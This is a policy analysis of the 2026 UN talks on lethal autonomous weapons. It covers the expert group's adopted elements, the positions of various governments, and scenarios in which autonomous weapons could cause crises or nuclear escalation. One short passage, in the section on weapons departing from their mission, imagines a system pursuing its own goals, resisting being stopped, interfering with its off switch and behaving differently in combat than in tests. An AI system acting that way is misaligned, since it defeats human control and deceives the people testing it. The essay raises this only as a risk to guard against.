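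Removing the limit on the number of engagements is a loss, because a weapon confined to ten square kilometres for an hour can still attack once or forty times. The ICRC wanted the limit restored because it gives scale a concrete meaning, while other delegations had considered it redundant.

### Legal reviews and testing

The wording on legal reviews became firmer. Under the December text, states "should" review whether a new autonomous weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and review later changes that significantly affect how it finds and attacks targets. By Friday evening, Türkiye counted this paragraph among those containing "must".

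The paragraph on weapons reviews changes less than it appears to. Mexico considered its wording fully in line with existing IHL, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), a transcript from 2 September. The paragraph restates a duty for states that already have to review new weapons and spells out how that duty applies to later modifications. It could have created a new duty for other states, but in den Bosch revised it on 3 September to allow for differing national obligations.

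The December draft called for testing in realistic simulations, training for operators, and steps against biased data and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In the same United Nations transcript, Mexico defended realistic simulations, arguing that tests must reflect the unpredictability of combat. It also welcomed references to predictability, explainability (whether people can find out why a system chose a target) and traceability (whether they can reconstruct what it did).

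Robert in den Bosch tried to save those terms on Thursday by explaining what each required. He acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms in IHL. Armenia still welcomed the safeguards on reliability that day, but the report the group adopted no longer included reliability or the other three terms.

Some of their substance remains. In den Bosch told the Preparatory Committee that the measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement covers much of what predictability means. It does much less for traceability, which investigators would need after an accident and which a general duty to understand a weapon beforehand cannot provide.

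### Accountability and unintended engagements

The last group of elements concerns responsibility. In the December draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain accountable for their decisions, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States must suppress violations and have effective internal means of investigating incidents that may have been unlawful. These duties already exist, and the draft applies them to autonomous weapons. In den Bosch softened parts of the section in September to reflect states' differing obligations, and shortened one paragraph so that it would not interfere in their internal affairs.

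The drafts also come closest to addressing strategic risk in this section. States should provide understandable controls, clear instructions and training to "mitigate the risk of unintended engagements", a phrase that appears once in the December draft. It would cover a gun that fires on the wrong aircraft, but the measures are all for the state that owns the gun to take. That state would not have to tell the aircraft's government what had happened.

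The words "escalation", "stability" and "nuclear" do not appear in the December draft. In den Bosch mentions none of these subjects in his summary of the adopted elements, and the changes he described in September mostly narrowed or clarified existing provisions. The final report is therefore very unlikely to have introduced them.

### Türkiye's conditions for joining consensus

Hours before adoption, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not alter existing ones. In Türkiye's view, each "must" applies to a state only as far as that state's existing obligations go. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, and it did not accept that the paragraphs reflect customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined.

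Türkiye attached similar conditions to the human role. On its reading, the references to control and human judgement set no new standard and do not require constant direct control. It also reads the ban on a weapon changing its mission as allowing autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person authorized earlier. Self-protection is a wide exception if it allows a drone to return fire. Türkiye also rejected any use of the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument, and any reading that would require states to share source code or training data.

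In den Bosch agreed to record the statement, and no other delegation spoke when he invited comments. Their silence does not make the statement the group's interpretation. But Türkiye was right on the immediate legal question, and states that wanted a stronger text had conceded the point. Portugal had told the group that it was neither negotiating a treaty nor developing new law, and France had said that the group had no mandate for a treaty.

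The United States took a related position on Thursday. It was content with the combination of prohibitions and regulation, but wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything else. Applied strictly, that requirement leaves little room for a new duty. If the elements became a protocol, the effect of Türkiye's statement would change, because a state that joined would have to comply with every "must" in the protocol unless it repeated its September conditions in a valid reservation.

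## The case for keeping the instrument to the laws of war

Türkiye's view that the elements add no new duties is close to what Russia, the United States and Israel want from the CCW. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want a binding protocol that goes further than existing law. Yet both camps would confine an instrument to how states carry out attacks, and neither proposed a rule on escalation or nuclear systems in its main statements of 2026. The first camp argues reasonably that more law will not make careless armies careful, and the second argues more convincingly that some weapons need limits that existing law does not supply. Their reasons for leaving out strategic risk are weaker. The most practical was that a modest text would be easier to agree on, but in November that text still did not win agreement to negotiate a treaty.

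### Governments that see no need for new law

Russia made the simplest case at the Preparatory Committee in September. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that international law already applies in full to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that Russia saw no convincing argument for adding restrictions or prohibitions as a precaution. Under Russia's approach, each state would choose its own form of human control. At the opening session a day earlier, Russia had said that the answer to problems with conventional weapons lay "purely in full compliance" with the CCW, its protocols and IHL, according to that session's transcript. It also accused some governments and campaigners of using humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to justify bans.

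New law might constrain only the governments that were already careful. A commander who attacks a crowded market breaks the same rule whether he uses a howitzer or an autonomous drone, and a government that tolerates this is unlikely to obey a new protocol.

But careful governments also need to know what the law requires. Delegations that accept IHL have argued for years about what it requires of someone who launches a weapon hours before it selects a target. Austria told the committee that without legal clarity there would be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Cuba agreed with Russia that IHL fully applies, but said this was not enough to ensure meaningful human control.

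The United States concedes part of this point. Its delegate told the committee that the experts still had to work out how existing IHL rules apply to the use of these weapons, and when and how states should review modified systems. The delegate asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups for particular legal or technical problems. But the United States wants that work to end in guidance. *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by *The Guardian*, describes the United States as preferring to let each state impose its own controls in line with IHL. Two navies could then follow the law in good faith but set their automatic guns quite differently, and discover the difference only when their ships met.

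One American proposal might help with that. The delegate suggested that states voluntarily tell one another how they implement IHL for autonomous weapons, which would also serve as a "confidence building and transparency measure". India wanted a similar exchange. Such an exchange is the closest the first camp came to addressing strategic risk, since a government that knows when a rival's weapons can fire by themselves is less likely to trigger them by accident. But the exchange would be about compliance with IHL, and a state could withhold whatever it considered sensitive, which would probably include the conditions under which its weapons open fire.

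Israel said less about the substance. It called the CCW the most appropriate forum, praised its balance between military and humanitarian considerations, and stressed that the experts' report left the legal nature of the elements open. Its position was clearer in New York, where it voted against the General Assembly's October resolution calling for negotiations. The other four opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus and North Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. China was among nine states that abstained.

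Russia also often speaks of balance, in its case between humanitarian concerns and states' "legitimate defense interests". Security here means a state's own interest in keeping a weapon, which diplomats weigh against the harm to civilians. This leaves out dangers that two states create together, such as a clash between their automated defences that neither government wanted. A delegation in Geneva can therefore discuss security at length without raising strategic risk.

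### Whether autonomy spares civilians

Russia claims that autonomous weapons have a humanitarian benefit too. Its delegate said they have "big advantages" that could significantly reduce the negative impact of their use, as judged by IHL, but gave no example. The usual argument is that a machine does not shoot out of fear or exhaustion, and can wait for a clearer view because it has no life to protect. If that is right, a strict rule could lead to more civilian deaths by making armies keep using cruder weapons.

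The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper from June 2026, replies that promoters of new weapons often promise more precision and fewer deaths, but the most technologically sophisticated of today's wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is good evidence that advanced technology does not make an army restrained, but weaker evidence about autonomy, because the destruction in those wars also came from ordinary bombs and commanders' orders.

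Neither side has much evidence from actual use. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites a report by the news agency DPA that experts have no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. Stop Killer Robots, in its 2026 briefing for governments, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, states that such systems are already reaching the battlefield in Ukraine. Some of this disagreement is probably about definitions. Until someone can compare strikes by autonomous weapons with strikes aimed by people, Russia's claim is a hope about future weapons, and it is a poor reason to reject limits on weapons that fall short of it.

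Even if autonomous weapons proved more accurate, that would help civilians near a target but would not settle much about strategic risk. A more accurate strike on an early-warning radar would alarm the radar's owner at least as much as a less accurate one.

### Rules built around the people harmed

The ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. It objects to them because they reduce the user's control over force, which exposes people to greater harm, makes international humanitarian law harder to follow and in effect hands life-and-death decisions to a machine. Existing law restricts these weapons but, in the ICRC's view, "does not provide all the answers". The ICRC also argues that agreed rules would spare developers costly redesigns, a commercial argument that governments with arms industries may find more persuasive.

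In August the ICRC proposed two additions to the experts' draft, so that the text would do more than restate IHL. The first would prohibit states from developing or using LAWS that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person can trigger, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted phrase comes from the treaty definition of an anti-personnel mine. A target profile is the pattern a weapon's sensors search for, such as the heat and outline of a human body. The ban would cover a drone that searches for that pattern but not one that searches for tanks, even though an attack on a tank would kill its crew.

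The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects makes sense because a person's legal status can change much faster than a tank's. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders stops being a lawful target at once, and a sensor that recognises a human shape may miss the change. IHL also forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, and using a machine that cannot recognise a surrender could break this rule. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of such violations.

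It also worries that police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary, and that armed groups, criminals and terrorists might acquire or modify them. Stop Killer Robots argued in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the experts in March, that developers can reduce bias in these systems but never eliminate it, so the machines would reproduce racism and other prejudices with lethal results.

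The proposal is hard to defend in one respect, which is that it applies "in all circumstances". If infantry attacked an isolated mountain post with no civilians for miles, an autonomous gun might save the defenders. An army that would otherwise lose its own soldiers might accept the risk of killing someone who is trying to surrender. The ICRC's argument from combat is a judgement about typical battles and does not exclude such a case. Its argument about spread is a better answer, because a gun developed for the mountain post will be used elsewhere. This is a good reason for the ban to cover development as well as use.

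The second addition is the line "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature." Under IHL, an object can be a military objective in four ways. A tank is one by nature, a mountain pass can be one by location, a school becomes one when troops use it as a barracks, and a ship being converted to carry troops can be one by its intended purpose. Only the first kind is fairly certain to have the same status when the weapon arrives as it had at launch.

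IHL allows attacks on all four kinds, so the restriction would bar autonomous weapons from attacking some lawful targets, and military planners would object to that. The loss is smaller than it looks, because a commander could still identify a particular ammunition lorry and send a missile to destroy it. A weapon aimed at a specific target falls outside the experts' characterization of LAWS. The restriction would matter most when an army could not find the lorry in advance and jamming prevented an operator from choosing it later.

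The text the experts adopted in September contains neither addition, and it is weaker than the drafts in ways that became clear only afterwards. The December draft banned states from using LAWS whose effects they could not anticipate and limit, but Brazil and the ICRC told the Preparatory Committee that the final text did not include this ban. France and Norway said the limit on a weapon changing its own mission was also missing, so it must have been removed in the last hours, after Türkiye had commented on it. The ICRC called the result "a missed opportunity" because it mostly restates general rules and gives little specific guidance to those who develop and use the weapons.

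Stop Killer Robots warned in August that the "broader importance of meaningful human control in the use of force" may get lost as the talks concentrate on compliance with IHL. A strike can be lawful even if no person really decided on it, and that lack of a human decision also makes autonomous weapons worrying in a crisis. But the campaign's demands follow from its aim of sparing individuals from death by machine. It mentions "escalating tensions" as a reason for states to show commitment to international law, and the ICRC says that risks to global security will be harder to contain once the weapons are widespread. Neither organisation proposes a rule based on these remarks.

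### Why both camps leave strategy out

The most obvious reason to keep the instrument to the laws of war is the convention's humanitarian purpose. The American delegate described dealing with humanitarian concerns in armed conflict as its common goal. Several parties understand that purpose more broadly. In September, France said that the CCW can address concerns "both humanitarian and security-related", Norway referred to the security implications of emerging technologies, and Japan listed security among the aspects the CCW considers. These were passing remarks in opening speeches, and none of the three went on to propose a measure on escalation. But the remarks do show that other parties could not simply dismiss such a proposal as a misunderstanding of the treaty.

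Britain argued from expertise, calling the CCW "uniquely suited" to work on LAWS because the forum grounds discussion in IHL, and asked that future talks keep drawing on legal, military and technical knowledge. Governments choose their own delegations, so they could send officers who understand missile warning if their experts on proportionality do not. Norway proposed adding meetings of specialists to the negotiations, as the parties had done when negotiating on explosive remnants of war, and the American subgroups could serve the same purpose.

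The British argument is also somewhat at odds with Britain's position on new law. According to Bot Mutiny, Britain did not join the 50 states that called in October for a mandate to negotiate, and in November it preferred a voluntary agreement. If the CCW is the best place to make rules on these weapons, Britain still has to explain why those rules should not be binding.

The last reason is a fear that strategic questions would prevent any agreement. Governments did not put it this way in September, but Russia's conduct gives them grounds for it. Its delegate told the committee that the Review Conference should take up new subjects only if they already had consensus. Russia then rejected work on explosive weapons in towns and cities and doubted that the subject fell within the convention's mandate. It is therefore unlikely to welcome a discussion of its early-warning radars in the CCW.

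Singapore's delegate shared in den Bosch's doubt about a treaty without the states that have significant autonomous weapons. Anyone who shares that doubt has a reason to keep the text modest enough for those states to stay.

The opponents stayed in the talks but still refused a treaty, even though the elements dealt only with IHL and the experts had already removed much of what the opponents disliked. In November, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Notizie.it's *Armi autonome letali* (2026) adds that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours for fear of leaving with nothing, and quotes a Brazilian diplomat complaining that other governments were "hiding behind Russia".

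A broader text might not have done better, since the elements might not have survived September with nuclear systems in them. But the governments that blocked a treaty objected to its legal force, and would have done so whatever the text covered. Treaty supporters therefore gained less from a narrow scope than they may have expected. A voluntary measure would not have met the same objection. The United States had suggested a voluntary exchange of information in September, and widening it to cover how autonomous weapons behave near a rival's forces would have required less of Washington than a binding protocol on targeting.

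## The case that targeting limits would also reduce strategic risk

An instrument could prevent some crises even if it never mentioned escalation. An autonomous weapon is less likely to hit something by mistake, including a rival's ship or aircraft, if its users can predict what it will do, confine it to a small area for a short time and switch it off. This is the best reason to expect a strategic benefit from rules on targeting, and it is a good argument about wartime accidents. It does not apply when a weapon does exactly what its users wanted and the rival's leaders still see the strike as a step towards nuclear war. Nor does it apply much to peacetime or to nuclear weapons themselves, because the GGE's elements barely cover either.

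### From fewer mistakes to fewer crises

Bangladesh came closest to making this argument in the GGE. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate described arms control in the last week of talks as a security calculation and rarely an act of goodwill. The delegate also called negotiating now "prudent strategic risk management", worried that technology and strategic realities would overtake whatever the experts had agreed. On the characterization of LAWS, Bangladesh argued that a person should determine each target in a group, partly because this "reduces the risk of unintended engagements".

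At the same meeting, Ireland's delegate pointed out that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the wider the area it covers. Ireland was concerned about accountability under IHL, but the same problem arises in a crisis, when a strait with no foreign warships at dawn may have two by noon.

Others have linked the weapons to escalation more loosely. Austria told the Preparatory Committee that a negotiating mandate would help to "prevent unintended consequences", according to the United Nations transcript. Five years earlier, the ICRC and several campaign groups wanted rules partly because they thought autonomous weapons made escalation more likely, according to Newstes' *В ООН прервали переговоры* (2021), a Russian summary of a Reuters report. These statements leave out how a rule on targeting would make a crisis less likely to escalate,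 but the steps are not hard to fill in.

Suppose an army sends out a weapon that attacks anything resembling a tank. It could mistakenly attack any unexpected object it meets, such as a neutral country's convoy or an enemy unit that has just agreed to a local ceasefire. If such objects turn up at random, the number it meets will be roughly proportional to the area it searches multiplied by the time it spends there. A weapon that searches 1,000 square kilometres for a day will therefore meet, on average, about 2,400 times as many as one that searches ten square kilometres for an hour. Reliable recognition software reduces the share of these objects that the weapon attacks, and a working off switch limits how many it attacks before somebody stops it.

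These limits work the same way whether a weapon unexpectedly encounters a school bus or a foreign frigate. Governments that refuse to discuss their nuclear radars in Geneva may agree to confine drones to protect civilians, which could also reduce incidents with rivals. Safeguards engineered into weapons bought for one war would also outlast it, since a navy is unlikely to remove a tested off switch from its boats when the fighting stops.

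The calculation assumes that dangerous objects are spread evenly across the map. Ten square kilometres around a missile submarine base can be more dangerous than 1,000 square kilometres of open steppe, and the elements let users limit the size of an area without requiring them to avoid particular places. The total number of errors also depends on the number of missions. If an instrument halved the error rate but made the weapons acceptable enough that governments flew three times as many missions, total errors would rise by half. An instrument could increase use in this way, but nobody knows whether it would.

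The argument was also stronger for the drafts than for the text the experts adopted, which omitted the references to predictability and several of the firmest limits. The main provisions left are that users can limit where and for how long a weapon operates, can probably deactivate it, and must be able to understand its anticipated effects. How much these would reduce strategic risk depends on the kind of failure.

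### A patrol boat fires in peacetime

Two states are at peace but dispute a reef, which one of them guards with an uncrewed patrol boat. The other state's coastguard cutter drives straight at the boat to make it turn, a common tactic in disputed waters. The boat's software classifies the approach as an attack, and the boat fires, killing four sailors.

If the software picks its own targets, the boat is a LAWS, even if the navy bought it mainly for surveillance. But almost nothing in the elements would bind the navy at that moment, because the rules on attack and the requirement of human control apply only in an armed conflict, which has not yet begun. In peacetime, the UN Charter restricts the use of force between states, and human rights law may protect the sailors, but neither contains rules on how a navy should set up an automatic gun.

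The shot itself may not trigger IHL. Many lawyers think any use of armed force between two states starts an international armed conflict, in which case IHL would apply from the moment the boat fired. But the ICRC's commentary on the Geneva Conventions makes an exception for force that results from a mistake, if the state does not endorse it. A government that truthfully blamed a software error might therefore be arguing, in effect, that IHL had never applied to the boat.

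The best reply is that most of the work on a weapon happens in peacetime. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS called for legal reviews, training and realistic simulations before deployment, and a boat that has been through these is safer in peacetime as well as in war. How much safer depends on what the engineers simulate. The draft called for people to understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations "in their expected use". If the navy expects to use the boat in war, nobody may think to test it against a coastguard captain who is bluffing.

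The delegates' own exercises had the same limit. During the last week of talks, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research ran four workshops where delegates discussed how autonomous weapons might comply with IHL in realistic situations. According to UNODA's published description, all the situations took place in international or civil wars. This was sensible preparation for a text about IHL, but it didn't require delegates to consider a collision at sea between two countries at peace.

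Late changes to the elements widened the peacetime gap. The December draft said that states "must" take its prohibitions and requirements into account when they design, develop and use LAWS. If engineers build a wartime rule into a boat, the rule still limits the boat in peacetime. Human Rights Watch reported that the final version no longer refers to design and development, so wartime law is now much less likely to shape peacetime behaviour in this way.

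After the shooting, the rival's government has to decide quickly whether someone ordered it, and outsiders often cannot tell. A News notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in an individual attack, and the boat's owner has a motive to blame the machine whatever happened. A reliable record of what the software did could make an honest explanation more believable, so the traceability requirement that the experts removed would have had a strategic use. The December draft required states to have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents, but only those that "may involve violations of IHL". If IHL did not apply to the boat, the duty probably would not either, and any findings could stay inside the government that owned the boat.

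### A drone destroys a launcher that can fire nuclear missiles

Russia has fired conventional Iskander missiles throughout its war in Ukraine, using a launcher that can also fire nuclear-armed ones. In a future war, a drone could search a forest for these launchers and destroy one. Its sensors might recognise the vehicle but be unable to detect whether the missile was nuclear-armed. IHL would not require that information for the attack, because the launcher is a military objective in either case.

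As with the radar at Armavir, the strike can comply with every targeting rule and stay within the area and time that the drone's users set. More reliable software would only help the drone find the launcher sooner.

When armies assess proportionality, they do not normally count an enemy's possible response as harm caused by their own strike. A lawyer could argue that if destroying the launcher might provoke a nuclear attack, the civilians who would die in that attack might count as part of the expected harm. But their deaths would follow from a separate decision by the enemy's leaders, and an officer who consistently counted such deaths could hardly attack a nuclear power at all. Nothing in the elements suggests that the experts wanted to change this practice.

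If a commander had already found the launcher and assigned it to the drone, the elements would not cover the strike because they exclude specific targets. New Zealand had wanted delegates to read that exclusion narrowly, so that it would not exempt such uses from safeguards that would otherwise apply. This version of the attack may pose less strategic risk, though, because a commander who picks out a particular launcher has had an opportunity to ask what it is for.

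A group of weapons that search for targets by type is more dangerous. Twelve drones could destroy twelve launchers and radars in an hour without anyone having decided that the enemy should lose so many at once. The enemy's leaders might mistake the losses for the start of an attempt to disarm them. Even the limit on engagements in the December draft might not have prevented this, because twelve drones limited to one strike each could still make twelve strikes.

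### When the safest target for civilians is a nuclear radar

Humanitarian and strategic limits conflict most directly over the ICRC's proposal to restrict LAWS to targeting military objectives by nature. The restriction would bar an autonomous weapon from attacking a bridge that an army was crossing, but would let it attack the missiles, military radars and warships that the ICRC lists as examples. Those include much of what a nuclear power relies on to detect and respond to an attack.

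Such targets also suit the technology, because a radar reveals its position when it transmits and a warship is a large metal object on open water. Israel's Harpy, a loitering weapon developed several decades ago, already searches for radar signals and dives at their source. If a treaty ruled out more ambiguous targets, armies would have another reason to invest in weapons like the Harpy.

An existing rule on precautions could add to the effect. When a commander can gain a similar advantage by attacking any of several military objectives, Additional Protocol I requires attacking the one likely to endanger civilians least. Headquarters and railway junctions are often in cities, while missile launchers are hidden in forests and large radars tend to stand in open country. A commander who follows the rule could therefore end up sending the drone to the radar.

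The ICRC's proposal would restrict attacks by autonomous weapons without making any unlawful attack lawful. Without it, these weapons could attack both the radar and the bridge. The proposal would also protect some infrastructure that matters to nuclear forces. Military communications may run through civilian telephone exchanges or commercial satellites, and power may come from a civilian station. These are military objectives by use, if at all, so the proposal would prohibit autonomous weapons from attacking them.

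The overall effect on strategic risk therefore depends on how far armies would shift their use of autonomy towards radars and ships, which nobody has measured. A government whose main aim was to avoid nuclear war would start by deciding which radars, launchers and ships autonomous weapons should never attack, rather than with the ICRC's list. The two limits are compatible, because a treaty could allow autonomous attacks on tanks and artillery while forbidding them on early-warning radars. But states would have to add the strategic exception separately, because the humanitarian rule does not include it.

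### Software recommends or triggers a nuclear launch

A program that reads warning sensors and advises a president to launch nuclear missiles is not a LAWS, because it does not engage a target and a person makes the decision. The main danger is that the president will trust its advice too readily, with perhaps ten minutes to decide and no way to check it. The December draft included a request that states counter this kind of automation bias, but only in connection with LAWS, so it would not cover this program.

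A program that could launch the missiles by itself would probably fall outside the elements too. Nuclear planners usually assign warheads to particular targets, such as bases and missile silos, long before a war. Such a target list seems to fit the exclusion for specific targets, since the program would determine only whether and when to fire. Brazil, supported by Ireland, Panama and Nigeria, had proposed a reference to the moment and circumstances of an attack, which might have brought such a system within the elements. The chair's closing explanation in the United Nations transcript includes no such condition.

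The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, in service from 1985, came close to this. It could pass launch orders to the missile force after an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. Without those officers, the system would have had the kind of automation that most alarms people, but the missiles would still have flown to targets that planners had chosen years before.

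The CCW covers only conventional weapons, a term it does not define, and this limit would then constrain a wider characterization. The December draft's characterization opened, in square brackets, with "Within the scope of the application of the CCW". Britain and France, both nuclear powers, insisted on a similar limit when they joined Additional Protocol I, declaring that its new rules did not apply to nuclear weapons. Under the CCW's consensus rule, either could block a broader reading of the convention.

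The International Court of Justice found in 1996 that IHL applies to nuclear weapons, and the December draft affirmed that it governs "the use of all weapons". A delegate could reasonably argue that the elements remind nuclear-armed states of duties they already have. But those duties concern whom and what a state may attack. They do not determine whether a person or a program may give the order to attack, beyond the general requirement that somebody make the legal judgements.

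The boundary also leaves out autonomous weapons that carry nuclear warheads. Russia has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Losing control of it would be far worse than losing control of any weapon the elements cover. Conventional drones that might hit a nuclear launcher are the part of the nuclear problem that the CCW's members could realistically take up.

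### Two automated forces react to each other

Two states are fighting over an island, and both governments want to keep the war small. Each has an artillery battery that automatically shells any position from which it detects a launch. Lawyers on both sides have approved the systems, which fire only at military objectives. One night a battery mistakes a flare for a launch and opens fire. If each battery takes ten seconds to return fire, the two will fire a total of 360 times in an hour, possibly before either government knows which side fired first.

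The elements apply to each battery separately. Its users can limit how long it operates, but even an hour, a short mission by military standards, would allow all 360 shots. They must also be able to understand its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Those circumstances include the enemy's software, which they cannot test against because no state at war would give its source code to the enemy. However many simulations engineers run on their own battery, they still have to guess how the other one will behave.

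The limit on the number of engagements would have been more useful here than the measures the experts kept. Suppose one battery may fire five times before a person has to authorise more. The other fires once by mistake and then only once in reply to each shot, so it can fire at most six times. The exchange ends after at most eleven shots, even though only one side accepted a limit.

Real fighting is less orderly. Batteries fire in salvos, and a commander under a genuine attack would want to lift the limit at once. Some delegations had considered the limit redundant alongside limits on area and time. That is roughly true for civilians living near a single target, but not when two machines are responding to each other every few seconds.

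Deactivation is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A commander who switches off one battery during the exchange leaves the troops around it undefended unless the enemy does the same. The commander would want some assurance from the other side before taking that risk, but the elements do not provide for any contact between the two sides. There may also be no time to deactivate a system, as Singapore pointed out for air defence, and a force becomes harder to slow down as it relies more on speed.

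### A weapon departs from its mission

If jamming corrupts a drone's navigation, and it crosses into a country that is not in the war and its operators can no longer reach it, the drone has malfunctioned, because it is not doing what its makers intended. A system pursuing its own ends would be working properly, but towards a goal that nobody had chosen, and it might try to prevent people from stopping it.

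Limits written to protect civilians should help most with malfunctions. Under the December draft, states were to ensure that people could deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it had a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" would have let a state rely on remote deactivation alone, which needs a radio link. The same jamming that sent the drone off course may also block the order to stop, but a timer needs no link and would bring the drone down when its mission was due to end.

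The CCW's amended protocol on mines already sets a firmer standard for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. The December draft on LAWS set no maximum failure rate. A maximum matters because armies want these weapons in large numbers. If an army launched 10,000 drones and the stopping mechanism failed in one of every thousand, ten would keep going.

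The limit on a weapon changing its own mission would not have stopped the lost drone, because the drone's position was wrong but its mission had not changed. The limit was better suited to software that keeps learning in the field, which the December draft mentioned. Under Türkiye's reading, which allowed self-protection, the lost drone could even have fired back at the neutral country's air defences without breaching the limit. When the experts dropped the limit, they removed a real but seriously incomplete safeguard.

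A system pursuing its own ends would be harder still to guard against. Tests are of limited use if the system behaves differently in combat, and an off switch helps only if the software does not interfere with it. The ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit would have fitted this case best, because a commander who suspected such behaviour could not lawfully have launched the weapon. In August, the ICRC had listed that ban among the provisions the experts needed to keep. Without it, a commander has to rely on the general IHL rule against indiscriminate attacks, which does not specifically address software and would not apply to the patrol boat in peacetime.

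Targeting limits therefore help most with malfunctions in wartime and hardly at all with nuclear launch. For each scenario, the table lists the closest provision in the adopted elements.

| Scenario | Closest provision | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A patrol boat fires on a rival's vessel in peacetime | Legal reviews, and the requirement that people can understand the weapon's effects | Rules on attack do not yet apply, and the owner has no duty to explain the incident to the other state |
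| A drone destroys a radar or launcher that also serves nuclear forces | Distinction, proportionality and precautions, with limits on area and time that users can set | A strike can comply with all of these, and no provision protects nuclear forces |
| Software recommends or triggers a nuclear launch | None specific to automation, although general IHL governs the strike | Advice is not a LAWS, targets chosen in advance probably exclude automatic launch, and the CCW covers conventional weapons |
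| Two automated forces react to each other | Limits on area and time that users can set, and probably deactivation | No limit on engagements, and no contact between the two sides |
| A weapon departs from its mission or nobody can stop it | Probably deactivation, as something users can do | No maximum failure rate, no specific ban on unpredictable weapons, and no limit on a weapon changing its own mission |

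## The case for separate rules on escalation and nuclear systems

Rules on lawful attack do not require a state to warn a rival, keep away from the rival's nuclear forces or explain an accident. Some governments and researchers therefore want separate rules. They propose markings and advance notice for autonomous weapons, an agreement on encounters between them, no-go areas around nuclear forces, and a commitment that only people may decide to launch nuclear weapons. The most practical rules restrict behaviour that a rival can observe, such as where a boat goes, because no state can reliably check another's software.

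### Pakistan and China in the CCW

Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) argues in unusual detail that the CCW should deal with strategic risk. A government that risks few of its own soldiers may be more willing to start a war. Pakistan expected autonomous weapons to make miscalculation more likely and pre-emptive strikes more tempting, so that a crisis could turn into "a spiral of reprisals". It also worried that anonymous operations, such as a targeted killing on another state's territory, might provoke retaliation elsewhere. It cited the aims in the CCW's preamble and called the security dimension "relevant and essential" to the experts' work.

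The rules Pakistan proposed are nearly all about humanitarian law, but one would also reduce strategic risk. It would ban states from developing, deploying or using any autonomous weapon that lacks "human control over the decision to use force". The ban would apply in all circumstances, so it could cover a patrol boat in peacetime as well as two artillery batteries trading fire in a war. Weapons that remained legal would have to allow a person to interrupt them at every stage.

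Pakistan also wanted to confine those weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, and to places without civilians. Like the ICRC's proposal, these limits would steer armies towards isolated radars and missile launchers. Pakistan later warned, in a submission to the UN on military AI, that AI analysis of intelligence could give a state false confidence in a counterforce strike, which is an attack on a rival's nuclear weapons. Its 2023 list has no exception to protect nuclear weapons.

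This is partly because Pakistan wanted to divide the work between forums. It told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2023 that the CCW discussions "pivot on IHL" and that other aspects of military AI also needed attention. Pakistan had asked the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva, to address those aspects by adding an agenda item on military AI and stability. The Conference also works by consensus and has not negotiated a treaty since the 1990s, so a state that blocks strategic rules in the CCW could block them there too.

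China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) deals more directly with loss of control. It suggests a ban on "unacceptable" systems, modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. An unacceptable system would be lethal, operate without human intervention throughout its task, and be impossible to stop once started. It would also kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn by itself until its abilities exceeded what people expected.

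The ban would cover only systems with all five of these features. It would not cover an unstoppable weapon that attacks only tanks, or a weapon that rewrites its own behaviour but has an off switch, even one that jamming could block. Any weapon that kills regardless of its target is already unlawful, so the ban would add very little. *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes a journal article that called a 2018 version of the list "somewhat narrow", which is an understatement. China would have had a serious proposal on loss of control if it had made either the inability to stop a weapon or uncontrolled learning sufficient for a ban.

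China's standard for acceptable weapons is stricter than its ban. Acceptable weapons must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The unstoppable tank-hunter would therefore be neither acceptable nor banned. But each country would decide on its own measures for meeting the standard. China said in the same paper that military AI should help to prevent unintended escalation. By November 2025, its *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW parties' annual meeting described the convention's role as addressing "humanitarian problems".

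### A security session without the nuclear powers

The General Assembly's informal consultations on autonomous weapons, held in New York in May 2025, included a separate session on security. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists experts from the UN's disarmament research institute and its office on drugs and crime as the first speakers. Fifteen states followed, including Algeria, Austria, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and Norway, and none of the fifteen has nuclear weapons.

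Six nuclear powers (China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States) had spoken at the consultations the day before, when in den Bosch briefed delegates on the CCW talks. They may have felt that they had said enough, or they may not have wanted to discuss their security in front of everyone else. Pakistan's absence from this session's list of speakers is the most surprising, given its 2023 paper. The governments that did take part could describe the danger of a nuclear crisis but could do little to reduce it themselves.

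### When two autonomous weapons meet

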